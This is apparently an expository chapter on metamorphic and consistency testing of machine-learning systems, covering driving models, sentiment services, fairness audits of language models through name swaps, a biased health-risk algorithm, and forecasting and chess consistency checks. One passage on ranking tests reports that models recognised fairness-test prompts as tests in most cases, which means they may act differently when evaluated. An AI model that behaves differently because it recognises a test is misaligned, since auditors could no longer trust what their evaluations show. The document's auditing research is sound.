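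Yuchi Tian, Kexin Pei and colleagues did something similar with photographs in *DeepTest* (2018). They tested three neural networks that predicted the steering angle from the view through a car's windscreen. All three had done well in a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. They blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated the images, changed the brightness and contrast, and added fog or rain. A driver would steer round the same bend at much the same angle in the rain, so the prediction should hardly change.

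"Hardly" needs a number. DeepTest accepted the angle for an altered image, θₜ, if

(θ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ is the angle recorded from a human driver, MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images, and λ is a tolerance chosen by the tester. With a larger λ, the test reports fewer violations. DeepTest found thousands of them, but it was not fully free of labels, since both θ and MSE depend on the human driver's recorded angles. The relation is also easier to defend for rain than for a sideways shift of the picture, which can look as though the car has drifted in its lane and ought to steer back.

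DeepTest added fog and rain as simple effects laid over the image. Mengshi Zhang and colleagues thought these unrealistic, so in *DeepRoad* (2018) they trained a generative adversarial network to turn pictures of sunny roads into snowy and rainy ones. Such a network is a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. They compared the steering angles for the two versions of each scene directly, without a human driver's angle, and again found thousands of inconsistencies in Udacity models. However, an image generator may also blur a lane marking or bend the edge of the road, and then a different steering angle might be right. Neither study put a car on the road, so the violations were wrong-looking angles for single pictures, not crashes.

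Zhi Quan Zhou, who had led the search engine tests, and Liqun Sun found a relation that was harder to dispute. In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019), they tested the obstacle detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The detector uses lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and records the reflections as a cloud of points, typically more than 100,000 per frame. Apollo uses a map to mark the area where the car can drive and is supposed to ignore points outside it. Adding a few stray points outside that area, such as reflections from dust or an insect, should therefore never make the detector miss an obstacle inside it.

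Zhou and Sun took 1,000 frames and added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points to each. Apollo then detected fewer obstacles in 27, 121 and 335 of the frames, respectively. The lost obstacles included cars and pedestrians. This directional relation needs neither a human label nor a tolerance. It is also based on Apollo's own design, which makes it the strongest of the driving tests. Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu in March 2018. Apollo's engineers accepted that it could happen and suggested further training on altered data; a learned detector may have no faulty line of code to correct.

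### CheckList and commercial language services

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues applied these ideas to language software in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which describes a method and tool called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities a model needs, such as coping with negation, names or spelling mistakes, and writes tests for each. Some tests are short sentences with known answers, and the rest are invariance and directional tests.

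Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate whether a text is positive or negative. Their relation tests used unlabelled tweets about airlines. Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a message of thanks for a new flight should not change the rating, and adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make the rating more positive. Small changes in the score are harmless, so directional tests like the second one failed only if the score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1.

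| Change to the tweet | Relation | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a neutral word with another | Invariance | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Add a positive phrase | Directional | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

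No service did best on every test. Google's failed most often when testers added a negative phrase, and Amazon's when they added a web address. A single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences. In about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, the team responsible for Microsoft's service found faults it had not known about, even though it already tested the model extensively. In a separate trial, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

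The failure rates were measured on the services of early 2020 and do not show how often the language models that companies now sell for the same work fail. Later researchers kept the division into invariance and directional tests, and used it for much larger trials and for tests that change which group a person in the input belongs to.

### From theorem to expectation

The relations in these studies have very different justifications. Xie and colleagues could prove that multiplying every attribute by the same number leaves a nearest-neighbour prediction unchanged, because all the distances scale in proportion and the same neighbours remain nearest. The search engine tests relied on help pages, and Zhou and Sun based their relations on the design of Apollo. But no theorem or manual specifies how far a steering angle may change in the rain, or how a sentiment score should respond to a new place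 name, so the tester has to propose a relation and defend it.

An expectation that is reasonable in general can be wrong in a particular case. Changing the destination of a flight should not affect the sentiment of a tweet, but replacing "Paris" with "Chernobyl" in "our hotel room felt like Paris" turns praise into a complaint, and a model would be right to change its rating. A person therefore has to check at least a sample of the violations before calling them faults. Large trials on language models later measured how many violations were false alarms.

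The literature does not yet fully reflect this change. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) keeps the strict definition, in which a violation shows that the program contains a bug. It applies this definition even to Google, where a longer query that returned more results would be "revealing a bug in the system". Ten years later, Zheng and colleagues still define a violation as a sign of a fault, but they say only that a changed label in their film review example indicates "a potential reliability issue".

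A single violation proves that a sorting program is faulty, but a sentiment model's developer doesn't claim that it is always right. An auditor therefore has to judge the model's violation rate against a standard that the relation doesn't supply: the rate the developer's claims allow, a competitor's rate, or the highest rate acceptable for the intended use.

Segura and colleagues describe an early method for testing systems whose output varies by chance, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer's statistical metamorphic testing. The tester runs the source and follow-up inputs many times each, then uses a significance test to check whether the two sets of outputs have the expected relation. Murphy and colleagues later used this method to find faults in a simulation of a health care system with randomly timed events.

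Violation rates also depend on the tester's choices. With Apollo, the rate rose twelvefold when the number of added points increased from 10 to 1,000. With DeepTest, it depended on the tolerance λ, and with the search engines, it depended on where the keywords came from. An auditor should therefore choose the source inputs, the size of the change and the tolerance before sending the first query, and publish them with the rate. Otherwise the developer can fairly object that different choices would have produced a different result.

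## 2017 to 2026: changing who a person is to test for unequal treatment

Under anti-discrimination law and ordinary fairness, a lender should treat two applicants alike if they differ only in race. To test this metamorphic relation, an auditor changes only a name, a pronoun or a stated group in a case and compares the decisions on the two versions.

Economists used the idea on employers first. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

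An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious. A model that starts each request afresh can judge both versions. Write x_a for a case in which the person belongs to group a, and x_b for the same case with the group changed to b. The test then uses the invariance relation

f(x_a) = f(x_b).

### Counting the people whose decision changes

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, built this relation into a tool called Themis. It generates imaginary people at random, changes the chosen attribute of each one, and reports the share of people for whom some change alters the decision. They called this share the causal discrimination score. Themis keeps sampling until the margin of error,

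z · √(p(1 − p)/r),

is small enough. Here p is the share found so far, r is the number of people sampled, and z depends on the confidence level. In the worst case, where p is 0.5, a margin of five percentage points at 99% confidence takes 664 people.

Most earlier work had compared the approval rates of whole groups. Galhotra and colleagues used an imaginary bank with green and purple applicants to show what this comparison can miss. The bank approves 30% of purple applicants at random, and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but a green applicant with little savings has no chance of a loan and would have a 30% chance if they were purple.

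They ran Themis on 20 systems that predicted income or creditworthiness from two public datasets. The designers of 12 of these systems had tried to prevent discrimination. One of the 12 was a decision tree meant to be fair to both sexes. Its rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing people's sex altered the prediction for 11.27% of them, and changing their race altered it for 38.40%.

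The score counts a person if even one alternative value of an attribute changes the decision, so an attribute with many values has more chances to raise it. Another system scored 98.1% for race and country of birth together, meaning that for nearly everyone, at least one other combination would change the prediction. The share of predictions altered by a typical change of race and country could be much lower.

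### From one pair to an average gap

A single pair proves little about a language model's treatment of race, because the decision may have changed by chance or because of something peculiar to one name. Gao and colleagues therefore gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, written for 6,006 real job advertisements. The profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

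Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the White-named candidate got a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. The violation rate is (b + c)/n, and the average gap between the groups is (b − c)/n. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the violation rate was 5.8% and the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

| Model | Pairs with different decisions | Violation rate | Gap in percentage points (positive favours White names) |
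|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

Random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they raise the violation rate but largely cancel out in the gap. Real discrimination can cancel out too, for example if a model prefers White names for some jobs and Black names for others. Gemma-4-31B split 2.3% of its pairs, the fewest of the 13 models released after 2023, so GPT-5.4-mini must have split at least that share. An auditor who reported only GPT-5.4-mini's gap of −0.14 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, would leave out these split pairs.

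Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether b and c differ by more than coin tosses would explain. The test ignores pairs with equal decisions, and its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). For GPT-3.5-turbo the statistic is about 186, and chance alone would produce a value above 10.8 less than once in a thousand times. The pairs were not independent, because each advertisement was used in four of them, but resampling whole advertisements led to the same conclusions.

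GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues think the bias reversed because of changes in post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and could not see how any developer trained its models. They also discarded replies that contained neither "yes" nor "no", so they could have missed a model that refuses to answer more often for one group.

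### Open-ended answers

Two pieces of advice are harder to compare than two decisions. Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Fairness Testing of Large Language Models*, wrote 11 relations for such answers and added one from an earlier framework, METAL. Some compare the replies to two prompts, such as the key skills for "an engineer" and for "a Catholic engineer". Others use a yes-or-no question to check whether the model considers its answer to one prompt suitable for the other.

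For three relations, the researchers asked a model for advice about people in general and then asked whether it suited a particular group. These relations revealed no bias in preliminary trials, so the researchers dropped them. GPT-4 wrote ten tests for each of the remaining nine, and the researchers ran all 90 on small versions of Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral. Two of the researchers judged the replies and found bias in 40 tests for Gemma, 28 for Llama 3 and 46 for Mistral, which is between 31.1% and 51.1% of the tests run on each model.

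Comparing two stated groups, such as a homosexual and a bisexual entrepreneur, exposed bias in 20 of 30 tests. Changing only a name exposed it in three. In one of these, Mistral advised Alex to delegate tasks at work, and Alexa to delegate them at work and at home. The low count may mean that the models treated names fairly, or that a name was too weak a cue to bring out a stereotype.

These are small numbers, and each test ran only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between replies. Romero-Arjona and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as an automatic judge. The researchers agreed with at least 85% of the cases it flagged as biased, but it missed about half of the biased cases they had found, so an auditor who relied on it would have reported far too low a rate of bias.

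In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), Salimian, Uddin and colleagues mostly changed the question rather than the people in it. They took 385 questions from BiasAsker, a collection of prompts such as "Who do you think are lazier, men or women?", and applied six metamorphic relations to each. An unbiased model should decline to choose under every wording. They put each version to six models three times and took the majority result.

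| Relation | Change to the question | Models with significantly fewer unbiased answers | Largest fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical preamble | Calls it purely hypothetical | 0 of 6 | 7.0 |
| Discussion preamble | Presents it as academic curiosity | 1 of 6 | 12.2 |
| Equality preamble | Puts both groups in identical circumstances | 3 of 6 | 11.4 |
| Similarity preamble | Adds a sentence on a related subject | 4 of 6 | 27.5 |
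| Attribute flip | Replaces "dishonest" with "not honest" | 5 of 6 | 12.0 |
| Group swap | Names the groups in the opposite order | 0 of 6 | 4.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B's share of unbiased answers fell the most, from 61.3% on the original questions to 33.8% on those with an added sentence. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 49.1% to 56.9% with the discussion preamble. All six models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The added sentences were also not always neutral; one was "Both men and women are portrayed as degraded."

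The result for the group swap is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. Salimian and colleagues compared the total number of biased answers before and after each change, not the two answers in each pair. A model that always chose the first group named would switch its answer every time the order changed, but both answers would count as biased and the total would stay the same. They could score each answer by itself because they had a rule that the right answer was not to pick a side. In effect, they used their relations to generate harder questions. No such rule exists for a loan application, so the tester can only compare the two answers in each pair.

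### Hiring, lending and triage in 2026

Audits of newer models have produced different results about which groups the models favour, if any. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several audits that used names. One found that models' advice was least favourable to Black women. Another used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries and found that models favoured White women. The audits used different models, names and tasks, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

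Lukk's (2026) study of charitable aid suggested that the format of the question was one explanation. The same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests for aid one at a time but penalised some minority applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 prompts to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates.

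None of the 36 comparisons they planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. On average, the five models shortlisted Black-named job applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Gao and colleagues had found that one of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by about one point. The results are compatible because a one-point gap in one model would shift the five-model average by only about 0.2 points.

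A null result means little unless the test could have found a bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Large biases of the kind they tested for are therefore unlikely in these models, but small ones remain possible.

Ranking identical applications side by side was useless as a test for unequal treatment. The models tied the four candidates every time, but they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. A tie may therefore reflect fair judgement, identical text or a model that has recognised the test.

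To avoid this, Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models rank candidates of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single request then contains a matched pair, and a bias shows up only in the average over many requests. The models' output identified these as fairness tests, unprompted, only 2% of the time. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race or gender on the rankings.

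Mistakes in matching can make a model look biased when it isn't. In a check with reworded instructions, job applicants with Black names seemed to be rated 0.32 points lower than those with White names. Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the Black and White names had been on different applications. When they compared ratings for the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

### When the swap changes more than the group

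Some differences in treatment are correct. A doctor would consider pregnancy in a woman of 30 with pain in the lower abdomen, but not in a man, so a model can correctly suggest a pregnancy test only for the woman. In such cases, an auditor can replace the invariance relation with a directional one. Changing "he" to "she" may add to the tests the model suggests, but it should not lower the urgency the model assigns to severe pain.

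According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 that race and ethnicity should not affect how doctors interpret lung tests. A model that adjusts its readings for race might have followed accepted practice before then, but it would violate a relation based on the new advice. An auditor of medical software should therefore state which guidance the relation comes from and when it was current.

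Names cause a different problem because they also suggest age, class and foreign birth. Someone named Dorothy is probably older than someone named Madison. The relation still holds in hiring, since an employer has no good reason to prefer a name whatever it suggests. But the auditor may blame race for a violation when the model was responding to class.

Researchers usually respond by using several names per group. Vohra and Ravikiran used five for each combination of race and gender, 40 in all, and checked whether leaving out any one of them changed the result. This protects against an odd reaction to a single name but not against an association that all five share. If every Black name also suggests a poorer background, averaging over the names will not separate race from class, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge. Choosing names that people associate with similar incomes would help more.

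Stating the race outright avoids the ambiguity, but models may respond more cautiously when race is explicit. Earlier work cited by Vohra and Ravikiran found that they respond more favorably to an explicit label than to an indirect signal of the same group. A name swap also leaves other cues unchanged. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions from dialect alone, and that a résumé's prose can reveal who wrote it even without the name.

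A 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, argues that experiments that change names can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. Passing a name test is therefore much weaker evidence about how a model treats people than about how it treats their names.

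A swap can also produce a person or a sentence that is unlikely to occur in reality. One of the datasets that Galhotra and colleagues used recorded sex and marital status as a single attribute, so their test for gender could change both at once. They also warned that age and education are correlated, so changing only one can create unrealistic people. Themis can restrict the test to a realistic population, but this may hide discrimination against unusual applicants.

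In text, changing who a person is can make a question unnatural or alter its meaning. METAL's relation puts "An agender person asks you the following question" before a question about stress, which few real users would write. Salimian and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus reject any new question whose meaning had changed, and it rejected 41 of a sample of 534, or 7.7%. Most of the rejected questions came from the attribute flip, which had turned "support Hitler" into "don't condemn Hitler". A person who reads a sample of the pairs before the test can catch such cases, as well as a "her" left behind after the name has changed to Michael.

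### An algorithm that never saw race

The most important failure of the paired test is that it would not have detected the racial bias in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health systems used its score as a measure of need. But because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally sick White patients.

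The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Anyone in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs gave Black patients lower scores.

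An auditor could not have found this by swapping race, because the algorithm did not use race as an input. Even if the auditor had added race to each record, every score would have stayed the same, giving a violation rate of zero. Checking the forecasts against actual costs would not have revealed the problem either. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the algorithm was predicting cost, as its developer had trained it to do. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe it as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that audits, which New York City already requires for some hiring tools, should examine who chose the prediction target.

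To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need had a smaller effect in a separate experiment. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the models predicted cost and 26.7% Black when they predicted chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu incorrectly attribute the larger rise in the simulation to this change of target.

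The manufacturer confirmed the bias using national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted costs with predicted health and removed more than 80% of the bias on one measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' health records to find the fault. A tester who could only query the algorithm might still have found a clue by using a metamorphic relation about need instead of race. The algorithm's inputs included diagnoses and past costs, so the tester could have kept a patient's diagnoses the same and lowered only the previous year's spending. If the score measured need, it should not fall much because a patient had received less care. The developer could reply that low spending is a sign of milder illness, and the test would not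 show which patients the lower scores harm. To work that out, the tester would still have to know that Black patients receive less care than equally sick white patients.

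## 2023 to 2025: consistency checks where no human knows the answer

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could find mistakes in a model that is better at a task than they are. They proposed consistency checks, which are metamorphic relations for questions whose correct answers nobody knows, such as exactly how good a difficult chess position is or who will win an election in 2028.

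Their general rule is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

The x's are inputs and the y's are their true answers, which exist even though nobody knows them. P and Q correspond to R_in and R_out and must be conditions that a person can verify. The tester checks Q on the model's outputs. For example, a football team cannot win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

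### Chess positions with the same value

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). They changed positions in four ways that should each leave a given player's score about the same.

Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, because nothing else in chess depends on direction. Swapping White's and Black's positions produces an equivalent game. Playing the only legal move should not change the score. Playing the move Leela recommends should not change it either, because the score estimates the result of best play by both sides, though a small drift is normal as the game nears its end.

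| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score shifts by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Make the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Make the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

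The rows are not fully comparable because the boards without pawns were random arrangements, while the others came from a database of games. Fluri and colleagues also compared each random board with seven rotated or reflected versions and recorded the largest difference, so each random board had more chances to fail.

Large failures were rare. The evaluation shifted by more than 0.5, half the distance from a draw to a win, for about 180 of the 200,000 random boards. But one bad evaluation can lose a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero because the move allowed White to checkmate.

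With eight times as much search per position, Leela's failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Random search is also inefficient for finding rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the boards that produced the largest disagreements and keeps the worst results. By their count, this adversarial search found up to nine times as many failures as random search. With a stronger setting of Leela, shifts of more than 0.5 occurred on 0.05% of random boards and on 0.2% to 0.5% of boards in three adversarial runs. Shifts of more than 0.05 were less common in the adversarial runs, at about 9% against 15%, because the algorithm selected for large ones.

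The algorithm needs only the engine's scores, so an auditor with black-box access could use the same approach if the query limit allowed. But the resulting violation rate would measure how easily someone can find failures, not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

The developers of a chess engine may also deny that these violations are faults. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had used similar relations to test Stockfish, another leading engine. They reproduced its results under the original conditions, in which Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead and many positions were artificial. Stockfish was much more consistent when they used positions from real games and deeper searches. For any given position, they found a depth beyond which the differences disappeared.

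The main cause was the order in which Stockfish considers the legal moves, which can differ between equivalent boards. Martin and colleagues concluded that this was "not a bug, but a feature" of how modern engines search. If equivalent positions get different scores, at least one score is wrong. But Stockfish's developers promise strong play, not exact scores after a short search, so the error isn't necessarily a defect they should fix. Deeper searches can also produce inconsistent scores. At a depth of 20 half-moves, Stockfish gave one side a slight advantage of 0.66 pawns in a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, but a decisive advantage of 2.17 after the two sides had changed places.

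### Forecasts and court decisions

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events years away. They used 380 sets of related questions and gave each set a violation score from 0 to 1, counting anything above 0.2 as a strong violation.

| Check | Question sets | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
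| Rewording must not change the forecast | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can move in only one direction over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check included sports records. A forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2032 cannot be slower than the forecast for 2028, because a record only improves. To measure how much of the inconsistency was due to chance, the researchers also sent the same question four times without rewording it. Chance accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

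GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check, but the figures don't show that it was worse at Bayes' rule than at negation, because the two checks scored violations differently. Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and the violation score was the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of 0.04 therefore reached the threshold of 0.2. To reach it in the negation check, the sum of the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to differ from 100% by 20 percentage points.

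For legal decisions, the researchers used a directional relation in which a worse criminal record should never turn a refusal of bail into an approval. They made ten altered versions of each of 1,560 real suspects' records, changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. For 78 suspects (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one. The violation rate per comparison was probably lower, because each suspect had several altered records.

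A second legal test shows how much an auditor can miss without access to the model's internals. A small language model predicted whether the facts of a case amounted to a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. When the researchers reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if it had already been close to 50%. When they instead reworded the fact that received the most attention, according to the model's internal activations, half of the predictions of no violation were reversed. An auditor with only black-box access could look for the sensitive fact by rewording each one in turn, but this would take many more queries.

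### A sure profit from inconsistent forecasts

Because Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each check, they couldn't say whether one kind of violation was worse than another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues solved this by measuring every violation as the money a trader could make from it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of not passing, and will buy bets at matching prices. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the bill passes, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not the bill passes, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

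Counting the profit per ticket has a drawback. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for the same two events also miss 100% by ten points, so they would count as equally inconsistent. But here one forecast puts the chance of the bill failing at 11% and the other at 1%, which is a much more serious disagreement. Paleka and colleagues therefore borrowed the payment rule of an automated prediction market. The trader may move each forecast from q to a new value p, and receives

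ln(p/q) if the event happens, or ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't.

A negative amount is a loss. The inconsistency score is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee across all possible outcomes. For an event and its opposite with forecasts a and b, it works out as

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With forecasts of 50% and 60%, the trader's best choice is to move them to 44.95% and 55.05%. If the bill passes, the trader loses about 0.106 on the first forecast and gains 0.117 on the second. If it fails, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The guaranteed profit is about 0.01. For forecasts of 89% and 1%, the same formula gives 0.057, more than five times as much. Consistent forecasts score zero. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the score was at least 0.01, so slightly inconsistent forecasts could still pass.

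### Which checks tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks and applied them to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models. The questions, drawn from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, concerned events after the models' training data ended. The forecasters were far from consistent. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites.

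The answers to these questions were known by the time of the study, so the researchers could also measure accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

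| Check | What consistent forecasts must satisfy | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditionals | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
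| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second inconsistency score, based on a statistical test instead of bets, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. Consistency therefore seems to measure something about forecasting that general ability does not, though the correlations are imprecise with so few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues accept that the relationship exists partly because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

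The choice of checks matters, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten, including negation and paraphrase. It would fail both conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. These two checks also had the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions, perhaps because a forecaster can't easily pass them by hedging.

Paraphrase checks can also miss a misconception that a model repeats however the question is worded. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

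### Stronger forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Later studies disagree about how consistent newer models are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models correctly handled mutually exclusive events and events where one contains the other, and called this ability "largely mature". But *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found inconsistency in all 15 models tested, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

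Andrews and Sarkar gave the models 60 days of returns for a stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination, putting each of the 14 questions in a separate session. In one case, the model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. If tickets paying $1 were priced at these probabilities, a trader could buy one on each of the first two outcomes for a total of 78.33 cents, sell one on the combined outcome for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever the stock did.

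They calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked from any combination of bets on the 14 forecasts, rather than choosing particular checks. The average ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was therefore more consistent than the most capable models tested.

The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This supports consistency as a guide to accuracy more strongly than the 2024 results did, but it comes from one narrow task. Some of the models' training data also extended past the dates they were forecasting. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and consistent, which could inflate the correlation. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in consistency went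 with a modest difference in accuracy.

The researchers also varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B the questions. Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made its forecasts significantly less consistent, and a remark that the user's gut feeling was 70% had a much larger effect. When all 14 questions appeared in one prompt, the inconsistency almost vanished. Across all five repetitions, 95% of the answers were identical, so chance was not the main cause of the inconsistency. An auditor who asks related questions together may miss contradictions that users would see if they asked the questions separately.

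### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can avoid every Dutch book and still be useless. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that no Dutch book exists against a set of forecasts if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. The theorem doesn't require that distribution to resemble the real world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1, and they are consistent with each other.

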